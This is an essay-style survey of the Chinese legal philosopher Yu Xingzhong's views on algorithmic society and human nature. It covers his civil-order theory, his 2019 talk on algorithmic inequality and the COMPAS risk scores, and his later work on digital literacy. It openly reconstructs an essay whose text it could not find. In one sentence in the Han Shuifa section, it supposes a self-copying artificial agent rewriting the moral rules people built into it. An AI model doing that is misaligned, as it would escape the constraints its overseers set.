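# Yu Xingzhong's Essay "Algorithmic Society and Human Nature"

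## Yu Xingzhong's ideas before the essay

"Algorithmic Society and Human Nature" (算法社会与人的秉性) is an essay by the Chinese legal philosopher Yu Xingzhong (於兴中), published in the journal *China Law Review* around 2018. It is about what happens to people and law when algorithms make more and more of a society's decisions. An algorithm here is a set of instructions that a computer follows to carry out a task, most often sorting, scoring or ranking people. "Human nature" translates *bingxing* (秉性), Yu's term for the natural endowments that people share.

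Yu came to algorithms from social theory and legal history, and he already had a theory of how whole societies keep order and of law's place among the ways they do so. Much legal writing on algorithms deals with narrower matters, such as biased results or secret code, and readers can use the essay to judge whether such a general theory adds anything.

### From English teacher to legal philosopher

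Yu comes from Min County in Gansu, in northwest China. He took the 1977 university entrance examination, the first after the Cultural Revolution, and studied English at Lanzhou University, according to an interview in the University of Macau's UMagazine (2023). In 1983 he was assigned to a job in the foreign languages department of the Northwest Institute of Political Science and Law in Xi'an. Law schools treated their language departments as peripheral, and Yu began to consider a law degree to improve his prospects.

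In 1985 Yu met two visiting scholars, Eugene Kamenka, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alice Tay, who taught jurisprudence at the University of Sydney. They were writing a book on Marxism in China and brought him to Canberra for 18 months to help with Chinese materials. When he returned in 1986, he moved to the institute's law department. A year later R. Randle Edwards, a historian of Chinese law at Columbia, came looking for someone who could read the Great Qing Code, the law code of the last imperial dynasty. Yu went to the United States in 1988 to do that work.

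Yu then studied at Harvard, where he received a master's degree in law in 1991 and a doctorate in 1995, according to his University of Macau staff profile, *Xingzhong YU* (2022). UMagazine reports that he then spent three years at a Chicago law firm, taught briefly at Peking University and Harvard, and worked for more than a decade at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He held a chair in Chinese law at Cornell from 2012 to 2022, so the essay dates from his time there. He moved to Macau in August 2022. The research interests on his profile include "Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Reform" and "Philosophy of Heart".

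Kamenka and Tay probably influenced Yu's thinking. They sorted legal orders into a few broad types: one based on family and traditional ties, one for strangers who deal with each other through rights and contracts, and one that works by bureaucratic administration. Yu describes this scheme at some length in his article "Normative Dualism" (Macau Journal of Global Legal Studies, 2024) and concludes that it cannot explain Chinese law. His own theory nonetheless has a similar structure, with a handful of types that each cover a whole society, and China as the hard case.

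### Civil orders

The central concept is the civil order (文明秩序). Hu Qida (胡起达, 2015) set it out in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, in a review of Yu's book 法治东西 (roughly, "The Rule of Law, East and West"). People have to manage four relations: with one another, with themselves, with society and with nature. They need a basic framework in which to do so, and Yu calls that framework a civil order. By Hu's account it has four main elements:

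- concepts that people generally accept
- institutions that embody those concepts
- an authority that settles contradictions between concepts and conflicts between institutions
- a shared consciousness of order in the group

Yu distinguishes three civil orders by what ranks highest in each. In a legal order, law is the highest authority, and people have a strong sense of their rights. Hu's examples are modern Western Europe and the United States. A moral order grows out of networks of personal relationships. Its authority rests more on personal cultivation than on texts or institutions, and people take pride in harmony and are ashamed to go to court. Traditional China is the model. In a religious order, authority belongs to God and God's representatives on earth, so both the sacred text and its interpreters carry weight. Hu places the Islamic countries in this category.

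As Hu remarks, the three types look much like the familiar Christian, Confucian and Islamic civilisations. He answers that a civilisation includes everything from state institutions to everyday life, while a civil order is only the framework. This clarifies the concept but does less to justify matching each type to a region, since assigning a whole region to a single authority oversimplifies its history, and present-day China doesn't fit any of the three.

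For China, Yu coined a separate term, which Hu reports as 国家法制主义, or state legalism. Under state legalism, the government rules largely through law, unlike older forms of personal rule that relied on moral teaching, faith or charisma. But law serves as a tool of state-building and social control. The state is the only legitimate source of law and also interprets and enforces it, so law cannot do much to limit the state. A court is one government office among others, and a judge is an ordinary civil servant. Hu ends by asking whether China should keep these features or repair them as defects, but does not answer. The case does establish that whether a society has a legal order depends on the rank of law in that society and has little to do with the number of laws.

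The concept of civil orders appears in the title of Yu's book *Rule of Law and Civil Orders*, which came out before the essay. The University of Macau profile dates the book to 2006 in one place and 2016 in another, most likely for a first edition and a reissue.

### What "Normative Dualism" adds

"Normative Dualism" is later than the essay, but it is Yu's own text, whereas Hu's is a reviewer's summary, and it applies the theory to a single case. Its thesis is that Chinese rulers have long used one system of norms to maintain order and another to punish disorder. They maintained order through *li*, the rules of propriety. Law began as *xing*, punishment, and was used on those whom propriety had failed to guide. Yu argues that in the West a single system, whether religion or law, served both purposes.

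Yu finds a ranking of ways of governing in *The Family Sayings of Confucius*, a text that scholars long took to be apocryphal. Rule by virtue comes first, followed by the rules of propriety, what Yu calls government manoeuvres (policies and strategies), and finally punishment. The ranking rests on the doctrine of Yin and Yang, two complementary forces that ought to balance. The Han dynasty thinker Dong Zhongshu identified virtue with Yang and punishment with Yin. He assigned spring and summer to governing by virtue, and autumn and winter to carrying out punishments.

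Yu thinks the pattern has survived. China now has more than 3,000 courts, 200,000 judges and 600 law schools, but in his view it still lacks the rule of law, because policies and short-term administrative measures keep order day to day. He explains China's economic growth the same way, arguing that government policy did what contract and property law did elsewhere. The article uses one contrast to explain a lot of history, and it relies more on classical texts and striking examples than on systematic testing. But it expresses very clearly Yu's view that nobody can understand a legal system apart from the larger order around it.

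The article also distinguishes four conditions of a civil order. Orderliness is the normal one, in which the main elements agree with each other and with daily routine. In disorder, part of the framework malfunctions but its main body survives. Yu illustrates this by comparing the sequence 14235 with 12345. In orderlessness, the framework has collapsed but the routines it shaped continue, and society is in transition. Chaos has neither framework nor routine and marks the end of the order.

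Yu lists four signs of orderlessness: people question the ultimate authority, basic values disintegrate, institutions conflict, and collective consciousness fractures. These correspond almost one for one to the four elements in Hu's review from nine years earlier, so the theory of civil orders seems to have changed little during the years in which Yu wrote the essay.

### Why law goes with the intellect

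Yu links law to human nature in only half a sentence of "Normative Dualism", where he calls law "a manifestation of the human faculty of the mind". He doesn't name a matching faculty there for the moral order or the religious order, though moral feeling and a sense of the sacred would be natural choices.

It does contain most of an argument for the first pairing. A Western-style legal order is supposed to have its own method of reasoning, with general rules, fixed procedures, and a distinctively legal way of applying rules to cases. This method depends on the reasoning faculty. The Chinese tradition Yu describes relied instead on what he calls dialectical practical reason. People who reason this way consider any matter from two contrasting sides, rely on intuition and direct observation, and seek harmony in human affairs ahead of knowledge or truth. They have little use for formal logic.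 On Yu's account, a society that thinks this way will trust good judges and care less about good procedure.

One of his examples is a Tang dynasty case. A mother sued her son for failing in his duty to her, an offence for which the law prescribed death or life imprisonment. He was her only child, so either sentence would have left her with nobody to look after her. Dismissing the complaint would have been unlawful. The judge sentenced the son to imprisonment in his own home, to serve his mother. This barely complied with the law, and the judge decided the case by his sense of what mother and son owed each other.

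The pairing has weak points. Yu mentions that critical legal scholars in the United States now question whether a separate legal mode of reasoning exists at all. If they are right, law's tie to the intellect is too loose to support his contrast. The Tang judge was also using his intelligence, a quality Yu praises in model judges, and "mind" has a broad meaning in English. The opposition between reason and feeling is sharper in UMagazine, where Yu describes the modern world as dominated by rationality, rules and individual rights, and ancient China as giving more weight to human relationships. Since the interview and the article both came after the essay, they are weaker evidence than Hu's review for what Yu believed when he wrote it.

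### The term "algorithmic society"

The term "algorithmic society", the other half of the essay's title, was already in use. Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer at Yale, gave it its academic definition in a 2017 article on robotics and big data. As the Chinese legal scholar Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟) reports it in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency"), an algorithmic society is one that makes social and economic decisions by means of algorithms, robots and artificial intelligence. A country with many computers would not meet this definition if people used them only to write letters and keep accounts.

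Hiring is an everyday case. Suppose a company receives several thousand applications for one post. A program scores each résumé on features such as qualifications and past jobs, then ranks the applications. The recruiter looks at only the top fifty. The program has in effect made the decision for everyone else, and perhaps no one at the company will ever learn their names.

*Algorithms and Social Injustice*, a set of lecture slides from Singapore Management University, names no author but gives a Cornell address with Yu's initials. The slides list uses of algorithms in résumé sorting, social services, promotion and dismissal, credit, insurance, and estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. They refer to Balkin for the meaning of "algorithmic society" and treat AI, big data and the internet as only a prelude to it. If Yu wrote them, as seems likely, he had Balkin's sense of the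 term in mind. However, they cite an American bill of April 2019, so they are not evidence of what he had read before the essay.

### China in 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for developing artificial intelligence, and a surge of legal writing on AI followed. In 2019, Shen wrote that the question of how to regulate algorithms had entered mainstream legal scholarship within the previous two or three years, so suddenly that it caught people almost unprepared. There were other causes too. Shen points to a series of failures and scandals, including data leaks at hotel groups and at the credit bureau Equifax, a false missile alert in Hawaii, and fatal accidents with self-driving cars.

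The writing was often dramatic. Ma Changshan (马长山, 2018) announced a "legal revolution" in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet"), an article from a state-funded project on the ideas of the Communist Party's 19th Congress. Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2018), whose surname is a different Chinese character from Yu Xingzhong's, warned in *法律的"死亡"* ("The 'Death' of Law") that machine learning could take over law's function of keeping expectations stable. Both began from law and asked what the new technology would do to it. Yu Xingzhong had spent years on the prior question of why some societies put law in charge.

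## What the essay argues

A search did not find the text of "Algorithmic Society and Human Nature", an abstract, or any paper that quotes it. The argument here is therefore a reconstruction from the title and Yu's later remarks on the subject, and he may have argued differently in the essay. The essay's exact date, issue and page numbers are also unconfirmed. The second issue of *China Law Review* for 2018 is a plausible guess, since Shen cites another article on algorithms and law, by Zheng Ge, from that issue.

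### A reconstruction

The title names a kind of society and a set of natural endowments, and the obvious way to connect them is to judge the society by how it treats the endowments. The best guide to what Yu means by an algorithmic society is the set of lecture slides from Singapore Management University. The slides are almost certainly his, because they give the same Cornell email address as his curriculum vitae (Yu, 2016). Besides hiring and credit, they mention algorithms that choose who sees advertisements for jobs and housing, estimate the length of a prison term, and rank the news.

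On the endowments, a University of Macau profile reports Yu's view that machines can never replicate human qualities such as empathy and morality. In UMagazine, his ideal is a society in which morality and rationality both flourish. Neither statement mentions a sense of the sacred. Together they suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Algorithms make more and more of the decisions that shape people's lives.
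2. An algorithm works by calculation, so it extends the human intellect but has no moral feeling.
3. Human nature includes moral feeling as well as intellect.
4. A society ought to give room to the whole of human nature.
5. So a society that hands its decisions to algorithms gives one part of human nature too much room, and law should correct this.

Sentencing is a good test of this. Shen describes COMPAS, a program that uses an offender's personal traits and social background to estimate how likely he is to offend again within two years. It rated Eric Loomis, the defendant in a 2016 Wisconsin case, as high risk. Such a program can draw on far more past cases than a judge could read. But the Tang dynasty judge who sentenced a son to look after his mother at home did so because of what would happen to the mother, so a perfect forecast of the son's conduct would not have led the judge to that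 sentence.

Step 2 is easy to overstate, because a program could apply a humane rule without feeling anything. A legislature could, for example, instruct it never to send an elderly parent's only child to prison. The argument works only if moral feeling matters at the moment of decision, in cases nobody foresaw when writing the rule. It also requires that machines handle such cases badly, which needs separate evidence.

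Yu says only in general terms what he wants from law. In UMagazine, he calls on government and society to make sure that people use these technologies fairly and in line with fundamental human principles. The reconstructed argument suggests something more specific. If a decision lacks moral feeling, a judge with the power to depart from the program's score might supply it, but publishing the program's code won't.

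### Is human nature fixed enough to serve as a standard?

Step 4 uses human nature as a standard, but a standard is of little use if it changes along with what it measures. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, argues in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence") that human nature is changing now. He deliberately writes *ren de xingzhi* (人的性质), the properties of human beings, instead of *renxing* (人性), the usual Chinese word for human nature, because he means changes to biology and intelligence as well as to psychology, ideas or social life.

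Some of these changes happen inside the body. Gene editing can alter inherited traits, and implants can alter mood and perception. Han expects direct connections between brains and computers to have the deepest effects. If people could store their memories on a chip and swap them, one body could have several identities, and several bodies could share an identity. The current understanding of free will is based on the assumption that a natural person has a single identity. Han thinks that this assumption would fail, and that law, morality and everyday agreements would lose their basis.

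Humans have also fallen in rank relative to other intelligent things, although their bodies have not changed. AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, surpassed the best human players. Machines are also taking over professional work that people once saw as a mark of high intelligence. Han adds that AI does not mainly imitate the way people think, since scientists still know little about how neurons work together. He infers that intelligence can exist in several forms. If an artificial agent had goals of its own, humans would be one kind of rational being among others.

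Han defends accepting all this with a thought experiment. Suppose the earliest modern humans had shared today's worries. They might have refused cooked food because it would enlarge their brains, lengthen their lives and produce a few unusually clever individuals, making the group less equal. They might have rejected houses as the end of their culture, and clothes as an insult to the human body that also gave the wearer an advantage in cold places. If they had succeeded, there would be no modern civilisation and no debate about whether to go further. Han argues that anyone proud of civilisation has therefore already approved of people going beyond their present condition.

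This argument is effective against anyone who opposes all change. It is less effective at showing that any particular change is good, because the people who now judge cooking a success descend from those who cooked. It is also hard to reconcile with Han's own account of history. He says that the earliest of these humans had the same anatomy as people today, and that humanism until now has always dealt with a creature whose biology stayed constant. If so, houses and clothes changed how people lived but not their nature.

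Han names the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas among his opponents. Jonas held that humans must not become the makers of humans. Habermas objected to screening embryos, arguing that a child selected by others could not fully see itself as acting for itself. Han replies that both treat the human being of their own time as final. In his view, people achieved dignity gradually, so it can't be a reason to stop.

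Yu ends with what he calls reasonable optimism (合理的乐观). People extended their abilities by inventing AI, and he expects them to keep doing so, using gene editing and implants to raise human intelligence as machines improve. He thinks artificial agents, if they appear, would compete with people and spur them on. He sees a danger of inequality, since only the rich might be able to afford a brain implant, and he wants new principles of justice that give everyone access.

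One of his reasons for optimism is weak. He argues that if people stopped developing, AI would stay at its present level and could not threaten them. This is true only if people alone improve AI, and Han himself allows that an artificial agent able to copy itself could also rewrite the moral rules people had built into it.

Yu's best reply, which is again a reconstruction and not something he has written, could begin with the kind of machine at issue. A program that ranks job applicants does not alter anyone's genes or implant anything in anyone's head. Of the changes Han describes, only the loss of rank applies to such a program, and a person who loses to a machine at Go still has the capacity for pity. Human nature may well be stable enough for the society described in the slides.

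Yu could also point out that *bingxing* refers to endowments, which can stay the same while their results vary. Children are born able to learn a language, and which one they learn depends on where they grow up. Similarly, all civil orders could draw on the same capacity for moral feeling, and each could give it a different place.

I think the strongest move, though, would be to ask what makes Han's future an improvement.

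He writes of people being raised up (升华) and of promoting change in a reasonable way. He also holds that autonomy is and will remain a basic human trait, and that the universality of reason will survive gene editing and implants. He treats these as fixed and uses them as a standard. The disagreement is then about which traits belong on the list, and Han's list leans heavily towards intellect. He does ask whether a rational being must also have emotions and a sense of beauty, and whether these would give humans a special advantage if machines lacked them, but he leaves both questions open.

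The reply appeals to what everyone naturally shares, which would settle very little if implants of the kind Han describes became common and people could choose their traits. Even if human nature were fixed, we would still have to decide which parts of it deserve protection. Spite and favouritism are about as widespread as pity, so Yu needs a reason to prefer pity other than that it is natural.

Wang and Zhang face a similar problem in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*. They want AI development to protect people's natural instincts, but they also want people to remain useful, social justice to survive the technological gap, and culture to keep developing steadily when the means of passing it on become simpler. Most of these goals rest on values that need supporting arguments, and Yu's standard probably needs them too.

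### Do algorithms reshape judgment or only serve it?

Smith (2021) holds in *You Are Not An Algorithm* that people who let algorithms structure their lives pervert their nature without changing it. This would suit Yu, because human nature could then remain a standard even when people fell short of it. But it assumes that algorithms affect the people who live with them in ways beyond carrying out their wishes.

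Li and Liu (2025), in *Beyond “Reverse Adaptation”*, write that algorithms have become so personal and convenient that they offer specific guidance on what to do. Over time, they argue, this guidance obscures people's original will and choices, and people start adapting themselves to the algorithm without noticing. They become willing to let the technology transform and dominate them. Li and Liu believe this "reverse adaptation" weakens cultural innovation and leaves people unable to connect with each other. They recommend reflecting on it and aiming for a good life of "harmonious resonance".

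Suppose a woman starts posting photographs online because she likes them. She notices which ones the ranking program shows to more people and takes more like those. After a year, she looks at a landscape and sees only whether it would make that sort of picture. She would say this is her taste, and it is hard to prove her wrong. Teachers, friends and shops shape people's tastes too, so an "original will" free of outside influence may never have existed. It is better to ask whether she would still stand by her taste if she understood how she came to have it.

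Wang (2022), in *Human Evolutionary Effect of the Algorithm Development in Artificial Intelligence*, describes adaptation in the opposite direction. Humans once had to adapt to their environment, but intelligent algorithms are now creating an environment that adapts to humans. He warns of a self-pampering way of life and of information cocoons, in which people encounter only what already suits them. The two accounts are compatible, since a program that adjusts to a user's past clicks also influences later ones. But Li and Liu's account implies that judgment weakens because users give in to the program, while Wang's implies that it weakens because users rarely encounter anything that requires it.

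Huang Weiwen (2025), in *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Trust in Algorithms"), treats trust in an algorithm as a special kind of delegation that arises through dealings between the provider and the user. This describes a driver who lets a navigation program choose the route to her chosen destination well. It does not describe a job applicant whom a program ranks fifty-first when the recruiter reads only the top fifty, because it was the employer who delegated a task to the program, not the applicant.

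Evidence about users only partly supports Li and Liu. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The Algorithm Paradox and Institutional Responses"), report a large survey of Chinese users. Respondents were highly concerned about the risks of algorithms, but they often didn't act on that concern, and they weighed it against the convenience of recommendations. Someone who knows the risks and accepts them is still exercising judgment, perhaps badly. This counts against the idea that people adapt without noticing, though not decisively, since a survey would miss any adaptation respondents were unaware of.

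Some people also resist algorithms. Qiu (2023), in *The Evasion of Algorithm and Its Regulation*, identifies three ways they do this: staying out of an algorithm's reach, adjusting to meet its requirements, and confusing whoever runs it. Most people do not evade algorithms, and Qiu concludes that algorithmic power is effective on the whole.

Adjusting to an algorithm's requirements can look exactly like reverse adaptation. Shen gives the example of PageRank, Google's method of ordering search results. Google published its criteria at first, and the operators of advertising and phishing sites exploited them to climb the rankings, until Google became much more secretive. These operators changed their conduct to suit an algorithm, but they knew what they wanted.

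A change in how people behave is poor evidence that their judgment has changed. A proper test would follow the same people for several years and check how well they choose once the program is taken away. Without such results, reverse adaptation is only a plausible hypothesis.

Yu's argument, as reconstructed, does not depend on reverse adaptation. If a recruiter reads only the top fifty applicants, the one ranked fifty-first gets no moral attention from anyone, even if the recruiter's judgment is as good as ever. Reverse adaptation would make matters worse, because after ten years of this the recruiter might stop wondering about the rest.

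Qiu explains that evasion works because technology cannot turn every standard into a rule. A speed limit is easy to program, but a duty to drive with reasonable care is not, and borderline cases require someone to weigh the interests involved. Qiu would use better technology against simple evasion and tolerate the more complex kinds, relying partly on social norms to regulate behavior. For Yu's purposes, law has the most reason to keep a person in charge of the borderline cases.

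## How Yu developed the argument after 2018

Yu took up the subject again in a talk in Singapore in April 2019. The slides "Algorithms and Social Injustice" come from that talk and are certainly his, since Singapore Management University's *Xingzhong Yu on Algorithms and Social Injustice* (2019) summarises the talk under the same title and in much the same words. According to the university, the law school had scheduled the talk for 16 April, with two sessions by Yu and a panel discussion.

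### Three kinds of inequality

In much of the talk, Yu collects criticism by American writers. He borrows the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's description of an algorithm as an "opinion embedded in mathematics", and he cites books on how automated decisions treat welfare claimants and how search engines treat women of colour. Franklin Foer's book about the big internet companies is called *World Without Mind*. In the Singapore Management University slides, Yu gives it the heading "World without mind, or heart or soul", adding the last four words himself. Mind, heart and soul match reasoning, moral feeling and a sense of the sacred, so by 2019 he was probably considering all three when he thought about algorithms, though a heading is weak evidence.

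He then divides "algorithmic inequality" into three kinds, in three short pairs of terms:

- resource: ontological inequality
- distribution: teleological inequality
- alienation: epistemological inequality

Ontology is the study of what exists, teleology concerns purposes, and epistemology is the theory of knowledge. Yu adds no explanation, but one way to read the terms is to apply them to the hiring program. The employer has the data and the software, and the applicants have neither (resource). The program distributes interviews according to a purpose the employer chose (distribution). An applicant can't find out what the program measured, so she is cut off from a judgment about herself (alienation).

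If this reading is right, alienation is the most distinctive of the three. Most of the criticism Yu cites is about distribution, but fairer results would not remove alienation, because an applicant who gets an interview knows as little about the reasons for the decision as one who doesn't.

Most of the causes he lists are familiar: opaque systems, data monopolies, human bias and inadequate law. He adds that programs come and go faster than legislation, and that people tolerate the harms because they think the benefits are larger. The unusual cause is the "dark side of human nature", which he illustrates with gene editing and military use of new technology. He may have included gene editing because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins five months earlier. Yu was much warier of gene editing than Han Shuifa was. By counting human nature among the causes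 of the harm, Yu also concedes that not all of it deserves protection.

### The Broward County scores

Yu's most detailed example is COMPAS, the program from the Loomis case, which gives defendants a score from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias*, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years. Yu quotes their finding that only 20 percent of the people predicted to commit violent crimes went on to do so.

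The figure makes the program look worse than it was. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above "low" as higher risk, including those the company labels "medium". A medium score is hardly a prediction that someone will commit a violent crime. Violent crime is also fairly rare, and any forecast of a rare event produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 people in 100 will commit a violent crime, and a program flags 30 people, including 6 of those 10. Only one in five of the people it flags will commit a violent crime, but the rate among everyone else is about one in seventeen. A judge would learn something from that difference, though nowhere near enough to justify a longer sentence.

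For crime in general, ProPublica found that the program correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen defendants about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The company's own study had found 68 percent.

Yu's slide on ProPublica leaves out the finding about race that made the investigation famous. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

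Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis. It argued that the test was informative and unbiased because it sorted black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica's figures support the company on the similar rates, since 63 percent of the black defendants with higher scores reoffended and 59 percent of the white ones did. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classed as future criminals.

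Both sides had correct numbers, but they were measuring different things, and a program usually can't satisfy both measures at once. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 people, half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged by the program | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
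| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders the program misses | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will never offend again, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The designers could equalize these rates by flagging 24 more people in group B who will not reoffend. Group B would then have 44 flagged people, of whom 12 would reoffend, so a flag would be correct 27 percent of the time in group B and 60 percent of the time in group A.

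Better programming won't remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *R* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders the program misses. The flagged reoffenders make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − *R*)/*R* flagged people who do not reoffend. Dividing by everyone who does not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the rate of false alarms:

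false alarms = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *R*)/*R* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *R* and *m* but different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the program's flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), with COMPAS as her example. In ProPublica's data, about 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so *R*, *m* and the false alarm rate could not all be equal for the two groups.

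*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. Correcting this changes the reliability figures but has little effect on the error rates, so the racial gap in false alarms remains.

"Reoffending" here means a new arrest or charge, which creates a deeper problem. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing, and the equal reliability that Northpointe defended is partly an illusion. More arrest records would not settle whether this is the case. ProPublica mentions Canadian researchers who raised a similar possibility about another risk score.

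Paul Zilly's case matters more to Yu's argument than these percentages. Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and under a plea deal the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS had rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that term originally if he had not seen the score.

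A human judge with moral feelings and full authority made that decision, and the score still added six months to the sentence. Zilly complained that the score didn't reflect his conversion to Christianity or his efforts to quit drugs, both of which the judge was free to consider. Keeping a judge in charge is the remedy that follows most naturally from Yu's argument, but it isn't enough if the judge defers to the score.

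### What Yu's remedies would change

The first remedy in the 2019 talk is algorithmic accountability, the principle that companies are responsible for the results of the algorithms they program. Yu links it to transparency about an algorithm's purpose and structure, and to an American bill that would have made large companies audit their systems for bias. But before anyone can hold a company to account, somebody has to decide which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. COMPAS, for example, would pass an audit that checks whether scores are equally reliable but fail one that checks whether false alarms are equal. Choosing between these standards is a moral decision, though a legislature could make it in advance.

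Yu also wants people to become aware of a right to data. His model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes erase what others hold about them. In Broward County such a right might have exposed some errors. James Rivelli, a shoplifter, was surprised that his score was as low as 3, because he had spent five years in prison in Massachusetts, but he had no reason to complain about a low score. A right to one's own data also wouldn't reveal how the program weighs it, and Northpointe treated its calculations as proprietary.

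Yu's boldest claim is that consumer rights "will be most significant human rights in the algorithmic age". He adds that people must make sure nobody turns them into "an irrelevant person". The worry is sound, but consumer rights are a poor answer to it, because the people with most to fear from these systems often never chose or bought them. Northpointe's customers were the courts, not Zilly, and a job applicant isn't a customer of the company that sells the ranking program.

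The other proposals are legal supervision, a duty on scholars to tell the public how algorithms can help and harm it, an end to "techno-utopianism", and better data literacy. Yu closed the talk by saying that the algorithmic society raises civilisation to another level and may also be dehumanising.

### Digital literacy

Literacy was one of seven items in 2019. Three years later, Yu used it in the title of a book, *Digital Literacy: From Algorithmic Society to Web 3.0*, which the University of Macau lists under Shanghai People's Publishing House. Web 3.0 is a loose name for a future internet that large platforms would control less. China's *Legal Weekly* named the book one of its ten best of 2022 on the rule of law.

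The 2023 interview, which the University of Macau also published online, describes two of the book's arguments. One is that abuse of algorithms makes bias more systematic. A biased hiring program can affect applicants to every firm that buys it, not just those who apply to one prejudiced manager. The other is about the digital divide, the gap between people who can build or use new technology and those who cannot. Companies that own the best algorithms become more productive, people who know how to use them advance in their careers, and Yu expects the gap to grow unless governments act. He predicts that in his own profession, lawyers with technological skill will replace those without it.

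Yu's definition of digital literacy includes the ability to think about what a technology does to society, as well as skill with tools. That ability could help a judge read a COMPAS score sceptically. It would do less for Zilly, who could have understood the statistics perfectly and still gone to prison. Literacy narrows the gap between lawyers more easily than the gap between a defendant and the system that scores him.

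Yu's next publications were mostly about other subjects, such as the 2024 article on Chinese legal tradition. He returned to literacy on 9 October 2025 in a talk at the University of Hong Kong's *Symposium on the Jurisprudence of AI Regulation* (2025), under a title that translates as "Digital Literacy and the Epistemological Problem of AI Regulation". The title links digital literacy, the remedy he now emphasises, to the third inequality from 2019, which concerns knowledge. Regulators may be in much the same position as the job applicant if they too have to deal with systems whose workings they can't see.

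### The grandson who killed for an inheritance

Yu, who began to explore AI for legal reasoning in 1994, calls himself a "technological realist" in UMagazine. He prefers to work from what existing technology can and can't do rather than speculate about utopias. He grants that AI is making progress in drafting contracts, checking legal compliance and predicting sentences. But he objects that most algorithms don't explain their answers and lack moral considerations, which in his view keep law in line with a society's values. He draws his clearest link between law, machines and human nature when he says that moral questions may have no definitive answer, but that the considerations must fit "the fundamental principles of human nature".

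His example is a man who killed his grandfather to inherit the estate. The law as written let him inherit, most people thought that was wrong, and a judge used the principle of unjust enrichment to stop him. The facts match *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the majority held that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A dissenting judge argued that the statute was clear and that punishing the killer was a matter for the criminal law.

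The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose last book Yu translated into Chinese, made the case famous by using it to argue that law consists of principles as well as rules, so the majority was applying law rather than overriding it. On that view, the case is weaker evidence about machines than Yu suggests. A program can work with the principle "Nobody may profit from his own wrong" because it can be written as a sentence. The hard part was seeing that the principle should prevail over a clear statute, and even the judges disagreed about that. A language model would very likely side with the majority today, but that proves little because the case is in so many textbooks, and a fair test would need a case that nobody has written about.

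### Can machines replicate empathy and morality?

The interview opens with Yu's claim that machines can never replicate empathy and morality, but the wording is the reporter's. In the sentence the article quotes directly, Yu makes the much weaker claim that the human mind "remains unparalleled by machines". "Never" is a prediction about all future technology, which a technological realist should be slow to make.

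Later experiments count against the claim if it is about performance. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report four preregistered experiments with 556 participants, who read descriptions of personal experiences and judged written replies to them. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those from people chosen for the task and those from trained crisis responders. The result held when participants knew which replies came from AI.

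The pattern is similar for moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had about 900 Americans rate advice on 50 dilemmas from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Both studies measure what readers think of a text. Readers may favor fluency and patience, and neither experiment could show that the advice was right. People rating a reply to someone else's problem are also in a different position from the person who has the problem. Still, a judge's written reasons are also a text, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so it would be unwise to rest Yu's case on machines being bad at writing such texts.

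Moral feeling is different. A person who comforts a friend usually minds that the friend is suffering. A program could produce the same words without minding anything, and no rating of the words would reveal the difference. Yu's "never" has to be read in this second sense, because it already looks false in the first. But he would then have to explain what feeling requires and why no machine could have it, which he has not done in the interview.

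It also leaves open why the heirs in the inheritance case should care whether a program felt anything, if it reached the right result. One answer is that people want somebody to care about them, not only to be treated as if somebody did. Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, mainly because of replies that expressed shared emotion and care.

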